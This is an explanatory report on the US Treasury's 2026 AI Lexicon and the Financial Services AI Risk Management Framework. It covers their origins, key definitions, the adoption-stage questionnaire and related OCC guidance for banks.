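# The US Treasury's AI Lexicon and Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

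## Who produced the two documents, and why

The AI Lexicon and the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) are voluntary documents about artificial intelligence for US banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Lexicon is a glossary of AI terms, and the FS AI RMF is a set of tools for finding and limiting the risks a firm takes on by using AI. The framework's core is a table of 230 control objectives, which state what a firm should achieve to limit a given risk. Financial firms use AI to detect fraud, serve customers, model risk and trade. As Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* points out, these systems often depend on sensitive data and outside vendors, and both give hackers more ways to break in.

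The US Department of the Treasury announced the work on Wednesday 18 February 2026 in a press release, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, and promised six resources during February. Mcarthur (2026) reported the schedule for Bloomberg within hours in *US Announces Cybersecurity, AI Risk Management Initiative*. The AI Lexicon and the FS AI RMF came out the next day, 19 February. On 23 February, ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026) still reported that all six were due by the end of the month, but the remaining four, on identity, explainability, data quality and fraud, came out in March. ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) credits their release to an industry council rather than to Treasury.

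The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) published its commentary on the framework on 24 February, so the 1 March date that some blogs, including Leung (2026), give for the first two documents cannot be right.

### Who did what

Treasury convened the project and announced the results. The work was done through the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG), a partnership between government and industry.

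The government half is the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC). According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, it consists of 18 federal and state regulatory organisations, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and has worked to coordinate regulators since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Treasury Assistant Secretary Luke Pettit chairs it. The industry half is the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), a non-profit with more than 70 members, including JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the American Council of Life Insurers. Deborah Guild of the bank PNC chairs the council, and PNC's chief executive, William Demchak, sat on the AIEOG.

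A fifth body, the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), is relevant only to the FS AI RMF. CRI is a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations that writes common risk standards for the sector. It already had a cybersecurity framework, the CRI Profile, with an extension for cloud computing. Treasury's partners credit CRI as co-author of the FS AI RMF, and firms download the framework from CRI's website.

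The footnotes in *AI in the Crosshairs*, a client alert from the law firm Taft, list the FSSCC as publisher of the AI Lexicon and CRI as publisher of the FS AI RMF, though press coverage tends to call both documents Treasury's. Taft quotes CRI as calling the framework "industry-led". KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by staff of the consultancy who contributed to the framework, reports that more than 100 financial entities took part, from credit unions to multinational banks, and that NIST, the federal standards institute, also gave input. The companion papers were produced in much the same way. Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* describes an identity workstream co-chaired by two industry groups, with more than 130 expert contributors.

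Industry largely drafted the two documents, and they have less official approval than their release by Treasury suggests. Treasury praised them, and regulators sat in the group that developed them, but Treasury did not report in either February press release that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or any other member of the FBIIC had formally approved the text.

### The list of March 2024

The AIEOG's agenda is older than the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and most of it is in a report that Treasury published under the previous president. The group itself may well have come out of the plan, as Nextgov writes.

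Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on the safe development of AI, gave Treasury 150 days to report on how financial firms should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. Treasury responded with *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). The report is based on 42 interviews from late 2023 with financial firms, technology companies, data providers and anti-fraud businesses. Treasury cautioned that the findings reflected participants' perceptions and were not an authoritative assessment of how the sector used AI. It drew on an earlier partnership of the same design to find participants. That partnership, a steering group on cloud computing formed in 2023, led to a set of cloud tools in July 2024.

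The report ends with ten next steps. Set against the six resources of 2026, they look like this:

| Next step in the 2024 report | Resource in 2026 | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| A common AI lexicon | AI Lexicon | Closely. Treasury had proposed to write it with the FBIIC and the FSSCC |
| The capability gap between large and small firms | None | The FS AI RMF asks less of firms that use little AI, but does not help them build any |
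| The gap in fraud data | Paper on AI-enhanced fraud | Partly. The 2024 step was about sharing data; the paper deals mainly with attacks and defences |
| Coordination among regulators | None | Treasury had offered to map the rules that apply to firms and their vendors |
| A financial version of NIST's AI framework | FS AI RMF | Closely, though by a different route |
| Data supply chains and "nutrition labels" | Data nutrition labelling | Closely on labels |
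| Explainability of "black box" AI | Paper on explainability | Same subject, with guidance in place of the research that firms had asked for |
| Gaps in human capital | None | Firms had wanted training for legal and compliance staff as well as engineers |
| Digital identity | Two papers on identity and authentication | The papers go further. Treasury had promised mainly to monitor developments |
| International coordination | None | Treasury had planned to pursue this in talks with foreign governments |

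Each of the six resources derives from an item on the list, and the link is clearest for the lexicon. Treasury's interviewees could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and they complained that vendors described their products inaccurately. One firm preferred "augmented intelligence", to stress that the user still makes the decision. The interviewees all agreed that the sector needed a shared vocabulary.

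In 2024 Treasury planned to help set up a financial working group under NIST's AI Safety Institute to extend NIST's framework into a profile for the sector. The FS AI RMF kept that purpose, but CRI and the FSSCC led the work and NIST contributed. It is not a NIST publication, although its name suggests it is.

Four of the ten steps led to no resource. Three of these called for access to AI for small firms, trained staff, and diplomacy rather than a document. The lack of a resource to give small firms access is a serious omission, because Treasury found a wide gap between them and large firms. One large firm had about 400 people working on AI against fraud, while smaller ones relied entirely on outside providers. The fourth missing resource, a map of the regulations that bear on AI in finance, is harder to excuse, because a group that included 18 regulators could have written it.

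### What the AI Action Plan added

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and released the AI Action Plan, a policy roadmap, in July. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the plan as anchored in Executive Order 14179, one of Trump's own orders. The U.S. Treasury's press release of 19 February 2026, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*, sums up the plan as a call for "clear standards, shared understanding, and risk-based governance". Treasury had similar ideas before the plan, as its 2024 list already included a lexicon and a risk framework.

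Treasury moved from neutrality on AI to promoting it. In its press release of 27 March 2024, Treasury said that the 2024 report did not "endorse or discourage the use of AI within the financial sector". Two years later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it imperative for the United States to lead in innovative uses of AI, especially in finance, and Treasury said the project would advance, among other things, the worldwide adoption of American AI systems. The Action Plan provided backing for completing tasks that were already planned, now to promote growth as much as security.

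The subject matter also widened. Treasury had limited the 2024 report to cybersecurity and fraud, and expressly left out consumer protection, discrimination and financial stability. The FS AI RMF also covers fairness, privacy and transparency because CRI built it on the NIST framework, which covers them. The Action Plan is probably not responsible for this change.

### The NIST framework, and why banks wanted more

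The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for every industry at once. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions, which Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) explains in terms a bank would recognise. Take a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions:

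- **Govern** covers the policies and responsibilities behind everything else. The bank decides who answers for the chatbot and how much risk it will accept.
- **Map** means working out the context before the bank builds or buys. What will customers ask, what data will the chatbot see, and who loses out if an answer is wrong?
- **Measure** is testing. The bank checks how often the chatbot errs, whether it treats some groups of customers worse, and whether its performance drifts over time.
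- **Manage** is acting on the results: ranking the problems, fixing the worst, and continuing to watch the system once it is live.

Alongside the functions, NIST set out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Firms are supposed to look for these qualities as they map, measure and manage risks. The characteristics can conflict. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to explain, and the list alone does not determine how much accuracy a lender should give up.

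NIST's framework divides each function into categories and each category into sub-categories, but goes no further. The first sub-category under Govern, for instance, is that an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI. A compliance officer cannot tell from this what to do differently or what to show an examiner. NIST deliberately left those details open. SBS CyberSecurity, a firm that advises banks, considers NIST's decision not to write a checklist a strength, but says teams still need help turning the framework into practical controls and evidence. The Cyber Risk Institute's (CRI) *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the international Financial Stability Board, describes CRI's framework as the missing fourth tier beneath NIST's three. KPMG adds that many organisations believe they follow NIST's principles until they apply them to large language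 models, the systems behind chatbots, and find gaps.

All three have an interest in the answer. CRI publishes the FS AI RMF, KPMG sells services for applying it, and SBS advises the banks that would use it. Treasury's 2023 interviews are better evidence, and they support a milder version of the complaint. Many firms had drawn on the NIST AI RMF, and several were writing their own frameworks based on it and similar guides, which they used to match AI risks to their existing controls. They evidently found the NIST framework a useful starting point but too general to apply directly. A shared version would at least spare each firm from having to adapt it alone.

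### Risk, control objective, control, evidence

CRI's fourth tier uses four terms that people outside risk management easily confuse. The first control objective in the FS AI RMF, which KPMG reproduces, is a convenient example. It falls directly under the NIST sub-category on legal requirements.

The **risk** is what might go wrong. For example, a state might pass a law on automated lending decisions that nobody at the bank notices, so its software violates the law for months. The **control objective** is what the bank should achieve to prevent this. Here, that means identifying and monitoring the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to its AI, and building them into its policies and daily operations. A **control** is a specific step the bank takes to meet that objective, such as having a named lawyer review new legislation every quarter and amend the AI policy within 30 days. **Evidence**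 is the record showing that the lawyer does this, such as dated review notes and the policy's revision history.

CRI sets the wording of the objective but lets each firm choose its controls, so the same objective can apply to a credit union and a multinational. A small bank might subscribe to a legal update service, while a large one employs a team. To meet the objective in practice, even a bank with an excellent policy needs evidence, such as review notes, that it follows the policy.

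### Faster and safer

Treasury gave two aims for the documents, speed and safety, and its officials usually stated them together. Treasury's chief AI officer, Paras Malik, said the resources would "help institutions move faster with AI by reducing uncertainty". On safety, Derek Theurer, who was performing the duties of Deputy Secretary, spoke of protecting consumers. Cory Wilson, the official in charge of cybersecurity, spoke of helping small and mid-sized institutions in particular to deploy AI more securely.

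Treasury says the second aim serves the first, because better security and resilience lead to quicker and wider adoption. The 2024 report gives this some support. Some of the firms Treasury interviewed doubted that their existing risk frameworks could cover generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content), and Treasury thought this doubt was slowing their adoption. If so, a method for managing the risks should help.

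But Treasury also advised in the same report that generative AI might not be a viable option where a firm needs to explain how the system reached its output. A bank that works honestly through the framework's 230 control objectives will sometimes conclude that it should not deploy a system, or should not deploy it yet. That decision improves safety but slows adoption, and Treasury did not say in its announcements which aim should take priority in such a case.

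Both documents are voluntary, so each firm decides whether to use them. Treasury described the resources as "practical implementation rather than prescriptive requirements", and the law firm ZwillGen (2026) classes them as soft law that creates no new legal obligations. A bank may decline to adopt any of the framework's control objectives, including vendor checks and shutdown mechanisms for failing systems, which American Banker's article describes the framework as "mandating".

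## The AI Lexicon: what it defines and how it is meant to be used

The AI Lexicon is the simpler of the two documents. It focuses on "frequently used terms that have a specific meaning" when financial firms talk about AI, according to a description quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, and is not meant to cover the whole field. The U.S. Treasury Department describes its contents as AI concepts, capabilities and risk categories.

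The AI Lexicon mostly collects existing definitions. American Banker lists its sources as academic publications, government resources and existing standards. A bank that already uses NIST's vocabulary therefore doesn't have to learn a new one. The drawback is that the sources serve different purposes. Legislators define a word to settle what a law applies to, while engineers define it to build and test things, so their definitions often differ.

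The Lexicon is meant to make communication easier between a bank's legal, technical and business teams, according to American Banker, and Treasury also intended it for regulators and technology companies.

The Lexicon is voluntary, and American Banker reports that regulators will not use it to interpret regulations or contracts. Suppose a bank's 2024 software contract requires the vendor to disclose any use of "AI", and the two now disagree about whether a credit-scoring tool counts. Neither side could settle the dispute by citing the Lexicon, and a judge would start from the contract itself.

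A bank and its vendor can still agree to include a Lexicon definition in a new contract, and the definition then binds the vendor like any other term. The law firm ZwillGen, in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), expects both Treasury documents to become a reference in contract negotiations, even where no regulator formally adopts them. The bank should copy the wording in full or name the February 2026 edition, because the compilers may revise the Lexicon. Contract drafting is probably the Lexicon's most practical use, since it requires no action by a regulator.

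### Artificial intelligence, generative AI, agentic AI and bias

The Lexicon draws on existing texts, so the hardest choices in compiling it were between definitions already in use. The definitions below are from federal law, NIST and common usage, and are not the Lexicon's own wording. They show what a bank includes and excludes when it chooses one.

In a 2020 act, Congress defined **artificial intelligence** (15 USC 9401(3)) as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Under the definition, such systems perceive their environment, turn what they perceive into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options for information or action.

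The first part alone would cover almost any decision software, including a spreadsheet that rejects loan applicants below a set income. The three steps narrow the definition and, on a strict reading, exclude the spreadsheet, because a person typed in the income limit and no automated analysis produced a model. A credit score that software fitted to past loans is AI, even if the statistical method is decades old. But Congress did not make clear whether a system must perform all three steps or whether they describe how AI usually works, so lawyers could disagree about the spreadsheet.

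The definition of an AI system in NIST's 2023 framework leaves out the three steps and adds that such systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. A bank that uses this definition therefore has less reason to exclude the spreadsheet.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined **generative AI** as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content, such as text, images or audio. Trump revoked the order, but NIST had already used the definition in a 2024 supplement to its framework. The definition covers a customer chatbot but not a fraud model that only returns a probability. Classification is harder when a bank uses a large language model, which can generate text, only to sort customers' complaints into twelve categories. The sorter still counts as generative, because the definition describes the model rather than its use.

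The answer has had practical consequences since April 2026. That month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk management with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Model risk management is the practice of validating and monitoring the quantitative models a bank relies on. The three agencies expressly excluded generative and agentic AI models, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The complaint sorter therefore probably falls outside the guidance, while an older statistical program that does the same job may fall within it.

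15 USC 9401(3) does not separately define **agentic AI**. People generally use the term for AI that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions in other systems. A program that reads an invoice, checks it against the order and pays it would qualify, but a chatbot that only answers questions would not. There is less agreement on whether an agent must choose its own steps. The OCC's November 2026 framework for bank examiners gives the example of "a simple rules-based agent" with authority to start transactions. Such an agent follows instructions that a person wrote, so it may not be AI on the strict reading of the statute.

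**Bias** already means different things in different professions. Statisticians use it for a systematic error in one direction, but to a lawyer at a bank it suggests unlawful discrimination against borrowers. NIST distinguishes three kinds: systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history; computational and statistical bias, from data and methods; and human-cognitive bias, from how people think. NIST adds that all three can occur without any intent to discriminate.

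A credit model can be free of one kind of bias and still have another. Suppose it predicts defaults equally well for two neighbourhoods, but residents of one have lower incomes because employers discriminated against them for decades. The data scientist reports no statistical bias, and the lawyer takes this to mean that the model is fair, which the data scientist did not test. A shared glossary can help with little effort, as long as staff learn to ask which kind of bias a colleague means.

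### One bank, three inventories

Most AI rules at a bank depend on an inventory, a list of the AI systems it uses. If a tool is not on the list, nobody applies the rules to it. A small bank might have seven automated tools, all from one vendor. The vendor uses "AI" only for generative products. The bank reads the statute strictly and counts only systems that learned from data. An examiner reads only the first part of the statute and counts any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

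| Tool | Vendor | Bank | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chatbot | AI | AI | AI |
| Assistant that drafts emails | AI | AI | AI |
| Fraud model trained on past payments | – | AI | AI |
| Credit score fitted to past loans | – | AI | AI |
| Program trained to read income from payslips | – | AI | AI |
| Fixed rule that blocks large card payments abroad | – | – | AI |
| Script that moves money when a balance falls below a set level | – | – | AI |
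| **Total** | **2** | **5** | **7** |

Each of the three has correctly applied a defensible definition, but problems arise when they exchange information. The bank asks the vendor in a questionnaire how it tests its AI for bias. The vendor answers for the chatbot and the email assistant, so the bank learns nothing about the credit score, where bias would do the most harm. Later the examiner asks for a complete AI inventory, receives five entries and finds seven tools, so the bank appears to have lost track of two.

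If all three used the same definition, their totals would match, but the choice of definition would still matter. Under the vendor's definition, they would each count two systems, and nobody would ask about the credit score. Under the examiner's, staff would have to document a card rule that a programmer can check in a minute. Choosing a definition requires a judgment about how much software deserves oversight, which can't be settled with a glossary.

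The OCC's November framework avoids part of the difficulty. Examiners may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. The script that moves money might rank near the top by this test, although neither the vendor nor the bank counted it as AI. A bank would do well to record such tools even if it doesn't call them AI.

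Regulators can also change which programs a bank counts as models. The April guidance, which the OCC (2026) announced in a bulletin, replaced guidance from 2011, and Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies narrowed the definition of "model". A bank's model inventory could therefore have shrunk even though its software stayed the same.

### Executive Order 14434 and the change of name

The AIEOG had worked to build consensus on AI terms. Seven months after the Lexicon appeared, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and not to acknowledge the old terms "in any applicable setting". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) lists official correspondence,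 websites, reports and policy documents among these settings. Tony Thorne, who writes about language, asked in *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026) whether technology labels should depend on "consensus or decree".

The legal meaning stayed the same because Trump defined Super Intelligence by reference to the existing definition of AI in 15 USC 9401(3). In *AI by any other name?*, written for IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Dickey called the change a terminology challenge for governance programmes that leaves legal definitions unchanged for now.

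Trump did not require agencies to change documents they had already issued, so the AI Lexicon keeps its title. The FSSCC, which published it, is a private body and can keep using "AI" in later editions, though Treasury officials who announce those editions would presumably have to write "SI". Banks, vendors, and the state regulators in the government half of the AIEOG can also keep the old term because they are outside the federal executive branch.

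"SI" is harder for a bank to adopt than an unfamiliar abbreviation, which would need only a new line in its glossary, because "superintelligence" already has another meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A compliance officer who understood it that way could sincerely tell an examiner that the bank has no SI, even though a chatbot answers its customers. The bank in the example would then have a fourth inventory that lists no systems.

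The confusion will probably fade, because the government's definition is easy to look up. For now, federal usage is mixed. The White House website still carried the slogan "Lead the World in AI" three days after the order, according to Inside the Suits, and Giella reported on 6 December that some agencies still used the old term. Trump did not set a deadline for the switch.

A new statute could do more lasting damage to the common language. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence (SI), which made the draft due on 28 November. Banks can treat "AI" and "SI" as synonyms as long as both terms refer to the same legal definition. If Congress enacts a different definition for SI, some systems could be AI but not SI, or the reverse, and banks would have to review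 their inventories again.

### The OCC's own lexicon

The OCC is part of Treasury and belongs to the FBIIC, the group of regulators behind the AI Lexicon. It adopted the new name when it issued its framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November, with its own technical lexicon as an appendix. National banks therefore have two glossaries, issued within nine months of each other, both from groups that include their regulator. Where the two differ, a bank would be wise to use the OCC's terms with OCC examiners, since those are the terms in the examiners' framework.

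The OCC bases its definition of the central term on the same statute as everyone else. It defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that "Artificial Intelligence" previously covered under 15 USC 9401(3). Citing the executive order, it then adds "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". This addition should not change the number of items in a bank's inventory, because the inventory lists the technologies themselves. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, omits the added phrase.

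The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster. **Human-in-the-loop** generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, as when a loan officer reads each rejection letter before it goes out. **Human-on-the-loop** means that a person actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who watches a thousand chatbot conversations but cannot stop one meets neither definition. Vendors use "human oversight" loosely, and one that promises "a human in the loop" may mean only the second kind, so the bank should ask which before it signs.

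The OCC also distinguishes generative and agentic systems from other models. It says the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that its November framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The complaint sorter's label therefore helps determine which document an examiner will consult. "Generative" used to be mainly a technical description, but national banks now need a written rule for applying it to mixed cases.

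### Two more definitions, from the Cyber Risk Institute

The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), co-author of the FS AI RMF, also found terms missing from a glossary by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The FSB had published the glossary with its draft practices for AI and asked for comments on whether the definitions were clear. CRI praised the glossary's alignment with NIST and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but asked the FSB to add "AI red-teaming" and "confabulation" and proposed definitions for both.

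CRI describes **AI red-teaming** as adversarial testing in which multidisciplinary teams simulate realistic risk scenarios throughout a system's life to look for vulnerabilities, logical weaknesses or biases from training. It wants the FSB to distinguish this from penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a computer network. The distinction is useful because a chatbot can fail without a break-in. For example, it might reveal another customer's balance when a tester asks for it.

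Biden's 2023 executive order defined red-teaming more loosely, as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. A vendor that runs one set of hostile prompts before launch could reasonably claim to have red-teamed its product under that definition, but not under CRI's, because it tested only once and may have involved only engineers.

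**Confabulation** is CRI's refinement of "hallucination", the usual word for false statements by a language model. CRI defines it as a response that is completely consistent internally and seems logical, but is factually wrong or disconnected from real data. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI defined the word more broadly, as false content that a system presents with confidence, and also counted answers that contradict what the system said earlier in the same conversation.

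Suppose a bank charges $35 for an overdraft. Its chatbot tells one customer that the fee is $20 and gives a convincing explanation. It tells another that the fee is $20, then says two sentences later that it is $25. NIST's definition of confabulation covers both answers, but CRI's covers only the first because the second contradicts itself. Singling out consistent errors makes sense because customers are much less likely to notice them. But a bank using CRI's definition could report a lower confabulation rate than one using NIST's, even if their chatbots make the same mistakes.

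In its response to the FSB, CRI recommended that the FSB's final report cite the FS AI RMF. The response proposed new definitions but did not mention the AI Lexicon, even though CRI was one of the organisations closest to the project and this was an obvious occasion to recommend the sector's common glossary. CRI may have preferred to promote its own work.

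## The questionnaire that sets a firm's adoption stage

A firm using the FS AI RMF starts with the AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire, a self-assessment that places it in one of four stages: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded. The stage determines how many of the framework's control objectives apply to the firm, from 21 to all 230.

### Six dimensions and four stages

The firm compares its current practice with statements about six dimensions, which KPMG lists. In plain terms, they cover:

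- **Business impact:** how much the firm's decisions and results depend on AI.
- **Governance:** who oversees AI, and under what policies.
- **Deployment model:** how the firm runs its AI, and whether customers use it directly.
- **Third-party AI use:** how far the firm relies on AI from vendors.
- **Organisational goals:** what the firm wants AI to do for it.
- **Data sensitivity and criticality:** what data the systems process, and how much harm a leak or an error could do.

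The stages are based on three broader considerations: the business impact of AI, the technology in use, and scalability, meaning whether the firm could extend its systems across the business. KPMG describes each stage in terms of all three. The counts of objectives are cumulative, so a firm at one stage keeps the objectives of the earlier stages.

| Stage | Business impact | Technology | Scalability | Objectives | Added |
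|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions or business decisions | Legacy systems; no modern AI or in-house models | Isolated systems, unsuited to broad use | 21 | – |
| Minimal | AI for non-critical tasks only | No external-facing AI; no sensitive data | Separate applications with little integration | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes, but no critical business decisions | Wider use and more data; no in-house models | Potential for wider use, but not yet scalable | 193 | 67 |
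| Embedded | AI drives autonomous insights in critical functions | Autonomous decisions with sensitive data or in-house models | Fully scalable and integrated across the firm | 230 | 37 |

The Evolving stage is the hardest to apply. KPMG summarizes it as high-risk applications in live use, but the stage's description excludes critical business decisions. A lender whose software rejects mortgage applicants without human review has a high-risk application that also makes critical decisions, so the lender probably belongs in the Embedded stage even if it uses no other AI.

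The stage mainly reflects how much a firm relies on AI, so "maturity levels", as advisers often call the stages, is misleading. A bank that lets software make lending decisions across the business is Embedded even if the software is poorly tested. The governance dimension is an exception because it concerns how well the firm oversees AI.

### Why the first step is the largest

A firm that moves from Initial to Minimal takes on 105 more objectives, one more than the other two steps add combined. The largest increase seems to come at the wrong step, since Minimal covers only low-risk uses.

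The likely explanation is that much of the work is the same whether a firm uses one AI tool or fifty. A firm with no modern AI has little to control. Once its staff start using a single drafting tool, it needs a policy on what they may type into it, a check on the vendor, someone responsible for the tool and a plan for when it fails. At the later stages, the firm extends arrangements it already has.

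American Banker credits the stages with sparing banks effort on controls that do not yet apply to them. A firm in the Initial stage does avoid that effort, since it can set aside 209 objectives, but few firms can stay there for long. The trade magazine Independent Banker describes community banks that use Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents. Under KPMG's descriptions, using any of these tools would move a bank out of Initial. A bank with a dozen employees and one chatbot subscription then faces 126 objectives, more than half the framework, which is a lot to ask of the small institutions that Treasury particularly wanted to help.

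### How a firm resolves mixed answers

Few firms will fit one stage on all six dimensions. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that advises financial firms, explains the rule for such cases. A firm checks the six statements for Embedded first, then those for Evolving, then those for Minimal, and stops at the first stage where at least one statement applies.

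A firm's stage is therefore the highest one that any of its answers matches. A bank with five Minimal answers and one Evolving answer is Evolving. Averaging the answers would let a bank offset one dangerous system with several harmless ones. The drawback of using the highest stage is that one tool can determine the stage for the whole firm.

### A community bank with three tools

A hypothetical community bank uses three AI tools. Staff draft letters and emails with a writing assistant. A vendor's model scores card payments for fraud, and employees decide what to do about payments with high scores. The bank has also just added a vendor's chatbot to its website. The chatbot answers questions about fees and shows customers their balances once they log in.

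Its answers, judged by KPMG's descriptions of the stages, might look like this:

| Dimension | The bank's position | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Business impact | Drafting is not critical, but fraud scores influence which payments staff stop | Minimal for drafting, Evolving for fraud scoring |
| Governance | A general technology policy with a page on AI | Minimal |
| Deployment model | Staff use two of the tools; customers use the chatbot directly | Evolving, because of the chatbot |
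| Third-party AI use | Vendors supply all three tools, and the bank builds no models | Minimal or Evolving |
| Organisational goals | To save staff time, with no plan to rebuild the business around AI | Minimal |
| Data sensitivity and criticality | The fraud model reads card payments, and the chatbot shows balances | Evolving |

The bank starts with the highest stage, Embedded. It can rule this stage out because employees review the fraud scores, and none of its tools makes autonomous decisions in a critical function. If the vendor's model blocked payments by itself, the bank would be making autonomous decisions with sensitive data and might have to accept all 230 objectives. At least one statement applies at the next stage, Evolving, so the bank stops there, with 193 objectives.

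If the bank used only the drafting tools and staff kept customer data out of them, it would be at the Minimal stage. Adding the chatbot would move the bank to Evolving and bring in 67 more objectives, because customers use the chatbot directly and see sensitive data through it.

The bank's fraud-scoring model reads customers' payments and influences some outcomes, so on a literal reading the bank was already Evolving before it bought the chatbot, and the chatbot added no objectives. The bank could have argued that it was not yet Evolving, because customers never see the scores and an employee makes each decision. SBS CyberSecurity summarises the Initial stage as "limited, protective use cases", which could easily describe fraud detection. The argument was weak, because KPMG's description of the Minimal stage excludes sensitive data. A bank might still have made it in good faith about fraud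 scoring, but it cannot make it about the chatbot.

A simpler chatbot would be harder to assign to a stage. FTI Consulting gives the example of a bank that provides ChatGPT to all its employees and has a chatbot that only directs people to the help desk. FTI thinks that Evolving probably does not fit, in part because the bank does not intentionally process highly sensitive data through an external-facing system. But KPMG's description of Minimal excludes any external-facing AI, so the bank seems to fall between the two stages. FTI suggests Evolving as the cautious choice.

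Back-office tools can raise the same problem. Independent Banker also mentions community banks that use AI to report daily changes in customers' files. Customers don't see these reports, but the software handles their data, so a bank that considers itself a light user of AI could already be past the Minimal stage.

### Subjective answers and the incentive to rate low

To complete the questionnaire, a bank must know what AI it has. FTI points out that this makes the process circular, because building an AI inventory is one of the framework's tasks. The bank needs at least a rough list before it can learn which objectives apply, and a narrow definition of AI could leave the fraud model off that list.

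Even with a good list, people at the same bank may reach different answers. FTI asks whether giving every employee ChatGPT still counts as limited use for non-critical tasks. The manager who bought the licences for drafting emails might say yes, while a loan officer who pastes applicants' tax returns into it would have to say no. The correct stage can depend on habits that the person filling in the form doesn't know about.

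The bank also has a reason to choose the lower stage, because calling itself Minimal rather than Evolving lets it avoid 67 objectives, each of which would require controls and evidence. The bank scores itself, and nobody outside it has to approve the result.

The bank gains less from the low rating than it seems, though, because the framework is voluntary and the bank could skip those objectives anyway. The rating does let it tell its board or a business partner that it meets every objective for its stage. But that rating will be hard to defend if the chatbot later shows a customer someone else's balance.

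FTI recommends favoring the higher stage, since a bank that underestimates its use of AI may miss controls it needs. This advice benefits consultants, who get more work when a bank has more objectives to address, but it is sound for a bank near the boundary between two stages. ZwillGen advises firms to document their reasons when they depart from the framework or postpone parts of it. A bank that rates itself Evolving and records why 30 of the 193 objectives do not suit its tools is in a better position than one that rates itself Minimal and never looks at them. This takes staff time, and a small bank may have only one or two people to do all of it.

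Another weakness is that the questionnaire covers current practice, so the extra 67 objectives would formally apply to a Minimal bank that plans a chatbot only after customers had begun to use it. KPMG says a firm should compare itself with the objectives for its desired stage as well as its current one. The best time for the example bank to do this was before it signed the chatbot contract, while it could still ask the vendor for changes.

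### One stage for the firm, or a tier for each use?

CRI assigns one stage to the whole firm. With the OCC's November 2026 framework, a bank may instead assess each use separately by its consequences, authority and human oversight. The framework guides OCC examiners and does not set expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could matter, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how it affects customers and what permissions the system has. The bank may assess a use before deployment and again after any material change.

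State examiners have risk tiers too, which their agencies' umbrella group published in September along with questions to ask and documents to request, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the example bank is more likely to have a state examiner than one from the OCC.

The OCC illustrates its approach by comparing a simple agent that follows fixed rules but has authority to start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The simple agent could be riskier, because if it sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the money may be gone before anyone notices, whereas an employee can correct a bad draft before sending it.

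A bank with only the drafting model would be Minimal under CRI's questionnaire. If it added the payment agent and counted it as AI, it would probably become Embedded, because the agent makes decisions about customers' money without a person's approval. The bank would then have 230 objectives and a single label that doesn't show that the agent caused the change. The label would also cover the drafting model, which is no more dangerous than before. Under the OCC's criteria, the bank could put the agent in a high tier and leave the drafting model in a low one.

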